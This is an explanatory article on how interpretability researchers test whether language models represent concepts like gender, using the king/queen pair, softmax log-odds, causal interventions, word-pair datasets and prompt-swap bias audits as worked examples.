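# Counterfactual concept outputs in language models, with king and queen as the worked case

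## How a language model chooses between king and queen

Counterfactual concept outputs are words that differ in only one respect. *King* and *queen* are both English nouns for a reigning monarch, but they differ in gender. Researchers use such pairs to find out whether and where a language model represents a concept like gender. They change only the gender in the information the model uses, then check whether the predicted word changes from *king* to *queen*.

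Word2Vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers, became famous because taking the list for *king*, subtracting the list for *man* and adding the list for *woman* gives a result close to the list for *queen*. But Word2Vec gave each word one fixed list, so *bank* had the same numbers whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. Current models recompute the numbers from the surrounding text, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists. They therefore use two sorts of list, one that depends on the text so far and one that is fixed for each word, and they choose between *king* and *queen* by multiplying the two together.

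### From a text to a probability

A language model takes a piece of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text, either a whole word or part of one. Each model has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 by Barolo's count, and a word outside that vocabulary has to be spelled out in pieces. This matters for the choice of test words. LLaMA-2, an open model Meta released in 2023, builds *princess* out of "prin" and "cess", so it stores no single list of numbers for the word. *King* and *queen* are each a single token in that model, so for them "word" and "token" mean the same thing.

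The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the context, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, the vector at a given position takes in information from earlier positions but not later ones. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose browser tool *PatchLens* shows this process to lay people, describe the result as a running state that the layers refine step by step. The vector at the last position after the last layer is the context vector, λ, which the technical literature calls the embedding. The context affects the next word only through this vector.

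On the other side the model stores a word vector, γ, for each word it could output. (The technical name is unembedding. Some models, Google's Gemma among them, use the same list for a word at the input and at the output, but many keep two.) The model gets a score for a word by multiplying λ and γ number by number and adding up the products, an operation written λ·γ. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

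P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes each score positive, and adding one point to a score multiplies its exponential by about 2.72. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials, called the normaliser, makes the shares add up to one. Park, Choe and Veitch leave out the normaliser in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), the source of much of the theory of king and queen, and write that P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

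LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, has 248,320 entries and vectors of 2,560 numbers, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). It therefore stores about 636 million numbers for this step alone.

### Four words in two dimensions

The arithmetic is the same for a model of any size, so a small invented example can illustrate it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words, two English and two French, and uses vectors of two numbers. Its word vectors are *king* (−1, 0), *queen* (1, 0), *roi* (−1, 2) and *reine* (1, 2). The first number separates male from female, and the second separates English from French. The numbers in real models are not labelled in this way, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

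In the toy model, a text like "He is the monarch" produces the context vector (−1, −1), and "She is the monarch" produces (1, −1). The second coordinate, −1 in both, makes English words more likely than French ones. In the "He" context, the score for *king* is (−1)(−1) + (−1)(0) = 1, and the score for *reine* is (−1)(1) + (−1)(2) = −3.

| Word | Word vector | Score after "He" | Probability after "He" | Score after "She" | Probability after "She" |
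|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.776 | −1 | 0.105 |
| queen | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.776 |
| roi | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.105 | −3 | 0.014 |
| reine | (1, 2) | −3 | 0.014 | −1 | 0.105 |

*King* and *queen* swap probabilities between the two contexts, and so do *roi* and *reine*. The English words have a combined probability of 0.881 in both contexts, so the change affects the word's gender but not its language.

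### Why only the difference between two words matters

The probabilities in the table depend on all four words at once, since each of them adds to the normaliser. That would be a nuisance in a vocabulary of a quarter of a million. A comparison between two words, fortunately, is free of it. Write Z for the normaliser. The log-odds of *queen* against *king* are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

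log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (λ·γ(queen) − log Z) − (λ·γ(king) − log Z) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The two log Z terms cancel, leaving the dot product of the context vector and the difference between the two word vectors. In the toy model, that difference is (2, 0). After "He", the log-odds are (−1)(2) + (−1)(0) = −2, so *queen* is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as probable as *king*, which matches their probabilities of 0.105 and 0.776. After "She", the log-odds are 2. The difference between *reine* and *roi* is also (2, 0), so the French pair has the same log-odds as the English pair in each context, although both French words are much rarer.

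To see the cancelling at work, add a fifth word, *monarch*, with the vector (0, 0). Its score is 0 in either context. After "He" it takes 0.222 of the probability, *king* drops from 0.776 to 0.604 and *queen* from 0.105 to 0.082, and the log-odds of the two are still −2. Every word in the vocabulary could change its vector except these two and the model would go on preferring *king* to *queen* by the same factor. It also follows that adding one and the same vector to all the word vectors changes no probability at all, so the position of a single word vector means little by itself. (Some models add a fixed number, a bias, to each word's score. This shifts the log-odds of a pair by a constant which the context cannot influence.)

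Log-odds are the natural unit for measuring counterfactual concept outputs. The probability of *queen* can fall because *queen* became less suitable or because an unrelated word became more suitable, but the log-odds of *queen* against *king* depend only on the difference between the model's scores for those two words.

### Observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened

A tendency to predict *king* in texts about men does not by itself establish that a model's choice depends on gender. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and a short note on them, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, gives an example of each. The first level is observation, such as asking what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second is intervention, which asks what will happen if we act, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third is the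 counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different. If my headache has gone, for example, I can ask whether it was the aspirin that stopped it. Answers at a lower level do not settle questions at a higher one. Records of sales at the old price, for instance, don't show what customers will do when the price doubles.

Park, Choe and Veitch give an example of how observation can mislead in a language model. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from its context vector) could use signs of French as signs of maleness. In the toy model, consider a collection in which every French text is about a man, with context vector (−1, 1), and every English text is about a woman, with context vector (1, −1). A probe that uses only the second number will predict gender correctly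 every time. If that number represented gender, setting it to 1 in the English text about a woman, which gives (1, 1), should make the model favour *king* over *queen*. Instead, the log-odds of *queen* against *king* remain at 2 and the most probable word becomes *reine*, at 0.776, because the second number represents language.

Changing the gender and seeing whether the word changes therefore tests whether the model uses gender, which a correlation would not. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using an imagined probe that predicts sentiment from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This result would show that an outside classifier can extract sentiment from that layer, but not that the model uses it. Many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the vector. To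 decide between them, one has to change the vector and see whether the output changes accordingly.

A good test also checks that the probabilities of words unrelated to the concept don't change. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal change from male to female in the context "He is my". Probability moves from *father* to *mother*, while *friend*, which has no gender, keeps the same probability. The toy example meets this standard, since *monarch* has probability 0.222 after both "He" and "She". If the probability of *monarch* had doubled, the intervention would have changed something besides gender, even if *queen* were much more probable than *king*.

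The third level needs more care because the field uses the word "counterfactual" loosely. *Queen* is called the counterfactual partner of *king* because changing only the gender of *king* gives *queen*; the next section defines this formally. But comparing the model's probabilities for the two words after "He" and after "She" is an intervention, since it measures how the model responds to each context in general. Joshi and colleagues think that most claims about models phrased as counterfactuals are really claims about interventions.

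For a language model, the gap between the two levels comes from chance. Running the network twice on one context gives the same probabilities, but the model then draws a word at random according to them. Suppose the draw after "He" gave *roi*, which had a probability of about one in ten. What the same draw would have given after "She" depends on how the sampler uses randomness. If it settles gender and language with two separate random numbers and reuses both after "She", the number that gave French gives French again, so the answer is *reine*. If it draws new random numbers for every context, *queen* is the best guess. Both samplers reproduce every probability in the table, so no experiment on the probabilities can distinguish them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this point for language models in general, and gets a definite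 answer only by assuming a particular form for the randomness, called Gumbel noise.

### Where the change can be made

An experimenter can change the gender in the prompt, in the final context vector, or in the layers between them.

Changing the prompt means replacing "He" with "She" and running the whole model again. Park, Choe and Veitch use the pair "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". In the toy model, the context vector goes from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), so only the gender number changes. In a real model, other numbers may change too, because the two sentences may call up different associations. The prompt test is the closest to ordinary use because the model runs as usual. It shows that the output depends on the pronoun, but it doesn't show how.

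At the other end of the model, the experimenter can change the final vector. Here the experimenter leaves "He" in the text, lets the model compute (−1, −1), and adds (2, 0) before the softmax. Only the softmax follows, so the effect can be calculated in advance. The log-odds of *queen* against *king* rise by (2)(2) + (0)(0) = 4, from −2 to 2, while those of *roi* against *king* rise by (2)(0) + (0)(2) = 0. This change tests only the last step, though, and *queen* would become the most likely word even if no ordinary text ever led the model to a vector like the altered one.

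Interventions on the layers between the prompt and the final vector usually copy a vector from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues use landmarks as an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with *Paris* and "The Colosseum is in" with *Rome*. The experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run, and the later layers continue from there. If the answer shifts towards *Paris*, the copied vector was enough to cause the difference. If it stays at *Rome*, the information was somewhere else. For *king* and *queen*, the experimenter would copy from the "She" run into the "He" run and measure the log-odds of *queen* against *king*. This can locate gender inside the network, which changing the prompt or the final vector cannot do.

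It is also the hardest result to interpret. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful copy shows that one route is sufficient, but not whether there are others. The later layers also have to process a mixture of two runs that may never occur in an ordinary run, so some of the effect may come from where the patch was taken or how strongly it was applied rather than from gender.

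## How a concept variable defines its counterfactual outputs

The test requires a list of outputs that differ only in gender, whether the experimenter changes the prompt, the final vector or a layer in between. The usual definition behind such lists comes from Park, Choe and Veitch, who begin with the informal idea that a concept is any factor of variation that someone can change in isolation. Language is a concept in this sense because a translator can turn an English sentence into French without changing its meaning, and gender is one because an editor can turn a story about a man into a story about a woman without changing its language.

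### A hidden variable between the context and the word

For each such factor, the definition adds a variable, W, that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. For gender, W = 0 is male and W = 1 is female. The context "He is the monarch" makes W = 0 likely, which favours *king* and *roi* over *queen* and *reine*. W is called latent, or hidden, because an experimenter sees only the input text and the output word. Some contexts, such as "Long live the", suit a monarch of either gender, so each value of W has some probability.

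Y(W = w) stands for the output when W has the value w and everything else stays as it was. The two words Y(W = 0) and Y(W = 1), or Y(0) and Y(1) for short, are the counterfactual outputs of the concept. For gender, they form a random pair such as (man, woman) or (king, queen). The pair is random because it depends on everything apart from gender, such as whether the text is about royalty. W then determines which word in the pair is the output. The two samplers left open which word should be paired with *roi* if the model drew it after "He". By definition, it is *reine*, because the language stays fixed.

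The order of the two values is a convention, but it has to be fixed. Park, Choe and Veitch write male⇒female, with male at 0. In the toy model, subtracting the word vector of *king* from that of *queen* gives (2, 0), and reversing the concept to female⇒male would give (−2, 0). Without an agreed order, someone could list (king, queen) and (woman, man) together, and the two differences would cancel.

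The definition is usable because of a further assumption, that the value of W can be determined from the output word alone. W is 0 for *king* and 1 for *queen*. We can therefore use the list of pairs instead of observing W. The probability that W = 1 is the combined probability of the female words, which in the four-word toy model is 0.105 + 0.014 = 0.119 after "He" and 0.881 after "She".

Many words don't fit the assumption that each word has a fixed concept value. *Friend* has no gender, and *pain* is both an English word and the French word for bread, so its spelling doesn't determine its language. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), a parallel account that uses verb number (*is* versus *are*) as an example, drops this assumption. It treats the concept as a random variable that directly influences which word the model samples, so an experimenter can set the variable and let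 the model generate from there. Ordinary language models contain no such separate variable, so this is also a simplification.

People choose pairs such as *king* and *queen*, which differ only in gender, from their knowledge of English and without examining the model. The definition therefore does not imply that anything inside the model corresponds to W. For instance, only measurement can show whether the word vectors of all the pairs differ along one direction.

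The idea of a hidden concept variable came from image generation. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) studied programs that turn a text prompt into a picture by removing noise step by step. These programs can combine quite unrelated concepts in one picture, and Wang and colleagues treated each concept as a hidden variable linking the prompt to the picture. Veitch, who also worked on that paper, and his co-authors on a later one then applied the variable to language. Language is easier to handle in one respect, because a vocabulary is finite and *king* has one obvious female counterpart, *queen*, while any number of pictures of queens could be the counterpart of a picture of a king.

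### Gender and language together

The toy vocabulary has room for two concepts, gender (W) and language (Z), with Z = 0 for English and Z = 1 for French. An output then has two indices, Y(w, z). The four combinations appear in a diagram by Park, Choe and Veitch, in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster for their paper:

| | English (Z = 0) | French (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
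| Male (W = 0) | king | roi |
| Female (W = 1) | queen | reine |

Changing W alone moves down a column, and changing Z alone moves along a row. Two concepts are causally separable when Y(w, z) is well defined for every combination of values, so that every cell of such a table has an entry. Gender and capitalisation are also causally separable, with outputs *king*, *queen*, *King* and *Queen*.

The concepts English⇒French and English⇒Russian cannot vary independently, because three of the four combinations of their values have no matching word. Let W = 0 be English and W = 1 French, and let Z = 0 be English and Z = 1 Russian. *King* matches (W, Z) = (0, 0), but (1, 1) would require a word that is both French and Russian, (1, 0) one that is both French and English, and (0, 1) one that is both English and Russian. If the zeros instead mean "not French" and "not Russian", *roi* matches (1, 0)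 and *korol* matches (0, 1), but (1, 1) still has no match.

Separability depends on which combinations of values exist, not on how often they occur. In the toy model the two concepts are also statistically independent. After "He", female words get 0.119 of the probability on English words and 0.119 of the probability on French words. Suppose a model had learnt French from texts mostly about men, and gave female words only 0.02 of the probability on French words. All four combinations would still have words, so the concepts would still be separable. Park, Choe and Veitch also distinguish separability from independence. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language gives little information about its gender, but they allow that separable concepts may be correlated in ordinary text.

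The image version of the idea was stricter in some ways, because a picture shows a concept in its details. For example, sex and species, when the species are deer and humans, fail the earlier form of causal separability that Wang and colleagues used. The two concepts can vary separately in words, since there are male and female deer just as there are men and women. But in a picture, antlers mark a deer as male and nothing similar marks a man, so "make it male" changes the picture differently for each species.

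No ordinary English word has both a gender and a past tense, so a word table for male⇒female and present⇒past would be empty, although a sentence can easily vary both ("the queen speaks", "the king spoke"). Read strictly, the definition then makes gender and tense inseparable, which is almost certainly unintended.

### Where the pairs come from

Park, Choe and Veitch collected pairs for 27 concepts. For 18 of them they used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which other researchers had built to test analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for another eight, including all four pairs of languages, and a file of world capitals supplied the last. The number of usable pairs varies a great deal:

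| Concept | Example | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 |
| lower⇒upper case | always, Always | 34 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| adjective⇒un + adjective | able, unable | 5 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 |

Gender has only 11 pairs because both words of a pair must be single tokens in LLaMA-2. *Princess* is not a single token, so the pair *prince* and *princess* is excluded. The list therefore depends partly on the model's vocabulary.

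This filter doesn't remove another tokenisation problem, which is that a token that is a whole word can also be part of longer words. The French words *bas* (down) and *est* (east) are also fragments of *basalt*, *basil*, *estuary* and *estrogen*, so each token has a single vector for all its uses. Park, Choe and Veitch report that this effect adds a lot of noise, and they found no way to remove it.

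Some of the pairs fit the phrase "differ only in" poorly. *Bad* and *terrible* illustrate frequent⇒infrequent, but *terrible* is also worse than *bad*. *Ant* and *black* illustrate thing⇒colour, although changing one feature of an ant would not turn it into the colour black. The gender list fits better, but it has exceptions too. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives (he, her) as a male⇒female pair beside (king, queen). That pair changes the grammatical role as well as the gender, since the partner of *he* is *she*.

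### One pair fits several concepts

The pair (*king*, *queen*) fits more than one concept. It fits gender, but it also fits "k-word to q-word", along with (*kit*, *quit*) and (*kick*, *quick*), and "one playing card to the next one down", along with (*queen*, *jack*). The definition gives no reason to choose gender over the other two. If all three counted as concepts, and each had a single direction in the space of word vectors, the difference between *queen* and *king* would have to lie along all three directions, so the directions would be the same. To avoid this, the definition needs the unstated assumption that a pair belongs to only one concept.

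The whole list of word pairs defines the concept more precisely than one pair does. (man, woman) rules out both the letter and card interpretations, and 11 pairs will rule out most other silly ones, unless all the pairs share a second difference. If the male word were the more common word in every pair, the list would fit frequent⇒infrequent as well as it fits gender, and Park, Choe and Veitch count those as separate concepts. No experiment on those pairs could then tell the two apart.

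The defence is also weaker when an experimenter builds a direction from the whole list but measures the result only on *king* and *queen*. Park, Choe and Veitch tested changes of gender on 15 contexts that should end in *king*, including "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". *King* fits there because it is a playing card, so if an intervention moves probability to *queen*, calling the result a change of gender is at best half right.

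Even within monarchy, *queen* has two meanings, a woman who reigns and the wife of a king. The husband of a reigning queen is usually a prince, not a king, as with Philip, the husband of Elizabeth II. So *queen* is the natural completion of "She married the king and became the", but *king* is not the natural completion of "He married the queen and became the". The two words are counterparts for rulers but not for spouses, and the model has one word vector for both senses of *queen*. Other traditional pairs differ more in meaning. A governess is not a female governor, and *mistress* long ago stopped being simply the feminine of *master*.

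The label "gender" can also mean different things in different studies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) compares the king and queen work with research on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which gender meant the bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and". Both might report a direction for gender without having found the same thing. Lee and colleagues consider such a claim well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

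### Concepts without pairs

Most words have no counterpart under gender. This does little harm to the definition of gender, since an experimenter can leave *table* and *monarch* off the list. The definition has a bigger problem when a concept has no pairs at all. Truthfulness belongs to whole statements, so no word has an untruthful counterpart. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found a feature for it inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening that feature steered the model's text towards the bridge. The bridge was clearly a concept in the causal sense, but no word forms a counterfactual pair with *Golden Gate Bridge*.

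In the published version of their paper on categorical concepts, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give a partial answer by replacing the pair with a set. For an attribute such as *mammal*, they collect all the words that have it, including *dog*, *cats* and *Tiger*. The concept is then whether the output belongs to the set, so no word needs a partner. Sets can also be used to define "is a kind of". One attribute is subordinate to another when its set lies inside the other's, so *mammal* is subordinate to *animal* because every word for a mammal is a word for an animal.

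Subordinate concepts require a stricter rule about side effects. *Animal* and *mammal* are not causally separable, because every mammal is an animal. A rule that protected only separable concepts would therefore allow an intervention that made animal words more probable but also favoured dogs over eagles. The stricter rule also requires the relative probabilities of the subordinate concepts to stay the same. The conference slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) use the context "I have a" and the words *flower*, *car*, *tiger* and *dog*. If *dog* has probability 0.10 in that context and *tiger* 0.02, an intervention that doubles the probability of animals should raise them to 0.20 and 0.04, so that *dog* remains five times as probable as *tiger*.

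The method covers far more concepts when it uses sets of words instead of pairs. Park and colleagues built their sets from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and kept every category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma. This gave them 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, against 27 in the study with pairs. They also report that the hierarchy appears as right angles between vectors, though critics dispute the significance of this finding. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces a similar geometry to how often words appear near one another in text. The sets remain a workable definition either way, but if word co-occurrence explains the geometry, a hierarchy among the vectors is weaker evidence that the model has a hidden variable for each category.

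The answer is only partial because the theory still covers only the last layer, and the members of a set must still be single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that *Babe Ruth* therefore cannot be a member of the set of baseball players. They work in the middle layers instead, where a name can take up several tokens. For each level of a hierarchy, they fit a linear map from the model's vector for the lower item to its vector for the higher one. They then use the map to derive a direction for each higher item, such as "part of France". Given the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and count a success if *Germany* becomes more probable than *France*.

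In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate averaged 0.67 for places and 0.35 for research topics. The method could make the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but the model still treated LeBron James as a basketball player when the target was tennis. Across four models, on examples that all four had answered correctly beforehand, the rates for different subjects ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. Hierarchies of names therefore have some causal effect on the output, but the effect is uneven. This approach still doesn't cover truthfulness, because it has neither a partner word nor a set of words.

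### The ideal change of gender

Words without a partner also help define a clean intervention. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues define the ideal change after "He is my" exactly by dividing the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs, such as *father* and *mother*, and neutral words, such as *friend*. A word is neutral only with respect to a particular concept. *Monarch* is neutral for gender but has the partner *monarque* for English⇒French. The same division works for models that choose among images. When the concept is dog⇒cat, a picture of a dog and a bicycle is paired with a picture of a cat and a bicycle, but a picture of a dog and a cat is neutral because it already has both values.

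Suppose that a model gives five words the following probabilities after "He is my", and that an experimenter makes the ideal change:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| father | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| mother | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| brother | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| sister | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| friend | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Two smaller distributions produce the first column. The concept distribution covers only gender, with 0.9 for male and 0.1 for female. The off-target distribution covers what remains when gender is ignored, with 0.5 for a parent, 0.3 for a sibling and 0.2 for a friend. The probability of a paired word is the product of its probabilities in the two distributions, so *father* has 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and *sister* has 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The probability of a neutral word is its off-target probability. Park and colleagues call a distribution that factors this way concept-factorizable. The ideal change replaces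 the concept distribution, here with 0.1 for male and 0.9 for female, and leaves the off-target distribution unchanged.

Not every distribution splits like this. If *brother* and *sister* have 0.15 each and the other three words have the same probabilities as before the change, siblings still total 0.3. But the female share is 0.1 among parents and 0.5 among siblings, so no single concept distribution fits both pairs. Park and colleagues measure the probability that W = 1 by dividing the total for the female words by the total for all paired words. Here the result is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, which matches neither pair's female share. This result can also change when the balance within each pair stays the same. If the text turned from parents to siblings, so that parents totalled 0.1 and siblings 0.7, the measure would rise to 0.45.

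A distribution factorizes when female against male has the same log-odds in every pair, as in the table, where *mother* against *father* and *sister* against *brother* both start at log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. The toy model with *monarch* added also factorizes, since its English and French pairs always have the same log-odds. Its off-target shares are 0.685 for the English pair, 0.093 for the French pair and 0.222 for *monarch*, after both "He" and "She". Park and colleagues accept that real models may not always meet this condition. They need it to prove that dual steering, their method for changing a concept, disturbs the off-target distribution as little as possible, but the advantage they found for dual steering in experiments does not depend on the condition.

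A pair's log-odds depend on the difference between its word vectors, so the condition can hold in every context only if all the pairs have the same difference, in length as well as direction. A concept direction, as Park, Choe and Veitch define it, requires only the direction to match. If the difference between *reine* and *roi* were (4, 0) instead of (2, 0), gender would still have a single direction in the toy model. But the log-odds after "He" would be −2 in English and −4 in French, so the probability that W = 1 would depend on the language of the word.

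## Changing the monarch's gender in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to test whether a model uses gender, because it requires only the model's next-word probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch give "He is the monarch of England," and its "She" counterpart as an example of prompts that differ only in gender, but they avoid such pairs in their own experiments.

### Measuring the swap

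In the toy model, the log-odds of *queen* against *king* are −2 after "He" and 2 after "She". Changing "He" to "She" therefore raises the log-odds by 2 − (−2) = 4, which multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55.

The experimenter then checks a comparison that gender should not affect. The log-odds of *roi* against *king* are −2 after both prompts, so the swap has not affected the choice of language. The two words in this check must have the same gender. The log-odds of *roi* against *queen* fall from 0 to −4, but that drop comes from the gender change and is not evidence of a shift away from French.

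After "Long live the", the four most probable next words in LLaMA-2 are *king*, *King*, *Queen* and *queen*, so the capitalised pair should be measured as well as the lower-case one. The monarch prompt ends in a comma, so the model may well continue with "and" or "who", and the log-odds would then compare two words that it rarely produces. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* when they tested which pronoun a model would choose. "The" was sometimes more probable than any pronoun, so they scored only the pronouns. For monarchs, a prompt that ends in "the", such as "She rules England and is therefore the", should help.

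### What a clean pair of prompts requires

Park, Choe and Veitch state two conditions that a pair of prompts must meet if it is to differ in gender alone. Write λ₀ for the context vector after the first prompt and λ₁ for the one after the second. The second prompt must make a female output more probable than the first does:

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1.

And for every concept Z that is causally separable from gender, such as language,

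P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

The probability of each combination of gender and language must change by the same factor as the total probability of its gender. In the toy model, the total for the female words rises from 0.119 to 0.881, a factor of 7.4. *Queen* and *reine* each become 7.4 times as probable, and *king* and *roi* each fall to 0.135 of their original probability. Equivalently, the French share of the probability within each gender must not change. Here it is 0.119 before and after.

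Suppose the second prompt were "Elle est le monarque d'Angleterre", with the context vector (1, 1). Female words would again have a total probability of 0.881, so the first condition would hold. But *queen* would stay at 0.105 while *reine* rose from 0.014 to 0.776, so the second condition would fail.

The second condition is the hard one to verify, because it covers every separable concept and nobody has a list of those. In the toy model a single check is enough, since if the log-odds of French against English stay fixed, so does the second number of the context vector, and only the first can have changed. In a model whose vectors have d numbers, restricting the change to one direction this way takes d − 1 separable concepts with linearly independent directions. That is 4,095 concepts for LLaMA-2, and Park, Choe and Veitch have word pairs for 27, so a pair of prompts can pass every check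 an experimenter thinks of and still differ in something else.

Park, Choe and Veitch note that pairs meeting the conditions can be difficult to find in practice, so for their experiments they derive the change in the context vector from word vectors instead. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) agree in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, and add that even people find such sentences hard to write. To study language, they used translated books, which supply the same passage twice, but hardly any books exist in a second version with the sexes exchanged. The average difference between LLaMA-2's context vectors for French and Spanish passages lined up better with the French⇒Spanish word direction than with unrelated concepts, though the match was weaker than in their simulations.

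### What else changes with the pronoun

The monarch prompts are an unclean pair because changing the pronoun also changes the likely period and person. England had a queen until September 2022 and has had a king since, so a present-tense sentence about a reigning "she" probably dates from before that month. Few women have ruled England, so "She is the monarch of England," may also lead a model towards Elizabeth II, while "He" could refer to many kings.

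Such changes may not show up in the main measurement. Suppose the "She" prompt produced the context vector (1, −0.5) instead of (1, −1). The log-odds of *queen* against *king* would still be 2, and the effect of the swap would still be 4. But the log-odds of *roi* against *king* after "She" would be −1 instead of −2, and the French share of the probability would rise from 0.119 to 0.269. Only the off-target check detects this, and only for the concept it covers. Checking for a change in period would require another pair of words, perhaps *late* and *current*.

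"Monarch" makes clear that the person rules, but in other prompts, changing the gender can also change a ruler into a consort. One of the 15 contexts that Park, Choe and Veitch expect to end in *king* is "The prince matured and eventually became the". If we replace the prince with a princess, *queen* is the natural ending, but some of the change may come from the possibility that she got the title by marrying a king.

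Stereotypes about rulers interfere as well. Another of the 15 contexts is "He was known as the warrior". If "He" is changed to "She", the pronoun favours *queen*, but "warrior" may still favour a man. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a set of prompts to separate the influence of a word's meaning from that of stereotypes. In "The woman is nice, isn't", the meaning of "woman" calls for *she*, whereas in "The nurse is nice, isn't", only a stereotype does. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, the parts of the network that produce one kind of answer largely produce the other too, so an experimenter can't assume that the effect of swapping a pronoun comes from its meaning alone.

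Longer prompts need more than one change, and the changes have to be consistent with each other. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes fixed rules for this. For instance, "her" becomes "him" after a verb such as "gave" and "his" in most other places. The rules don't change quotations or phrases like "White House", where "White" does not describe a person. By the same reasoning, a gender swap should not change "queen" when it means a playing card.

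Names also complicate the swap because they signal more than gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models rank emergency patients, tests changes to gender and name separately. One version turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another keeps the gender but changes Keisha to Aaliyah. The audit excludes 22 cases, such as pregnancies, where swapping the gender would make the patient implausible. The equivalent name control for monarchs would replace Elizabeth with Victoria, which changes the queen but not the gender.

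### Prompts that leave gender open

Changing "He" to "She" raises the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by 4, but this doesn't show how much each pronoun contributed. For that we need a prompt with no gender in it. Jiang and colleagues use "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which establishes that the next word is about royalty but not whether it is *king* or *queen*. Suppose the toy model turned this prompt into (−0.5, −1), because it had learnt from texts in which most rulers were men. The log-odds would then be −1. Compared with this prompt, "He" would lower them by 1 and "She" would raise them by 3, so most of the effect would come from "She" reversing odds that favoured *king*.

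In other prompts, *king* has little to do with gender. *King* follows "The lion is the" because of the stock phrase "king of beasts". The prompt has no pronoun to swap, and changing "lion" to "lioness" may make the model predict a different phrase. If *queen* did not become more probable after this change, that would be weak evidence that a monarch's gender doesn't affect the model's predictions.

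The 15 contexts mix these types. Seven mark the ruler as male, with a pronoun, the word "male" or "prince", or the name Arthur. Five leave gender open, and the remaining three are about lions or playing cards. Park, Choe and Veitch also kept only the contexts for which *king* was LLaMA-2's most probable next word. This suited their aim of changing the model's output from *king* to *queen*, but it means that *king* was already more probable than *queen* even in the five open contexts.

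### Comparing the swap with a harmless rewording

Tests that swap gender words in prompts predate the theory of king and queen. WinoBias and Winogender (both 2018), CrowS-Pairs (2020) and StereoSet (2021) all compared a model's behaviour on sentences that differed in a demographic word, and attributed any difference to that word. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, object that models also change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. The effect of a gender swap should therefore have to be larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

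One test of gender swapping used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter to the diagnosis. One version of each question had all its gender words swapped. In the other, a different model paraphrased one sentence, altering about the same share of the tokens. The shares had to match because larger edits change more answers. On a separate question about managing a patient at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%. To check that the method could detect a real effect, the test also included 100 patient descriptions with the gender swapped, followed by the question "Is this patient male?"

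| Question | Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Diagnosis | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| "Is this patient male?" | Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 3% |
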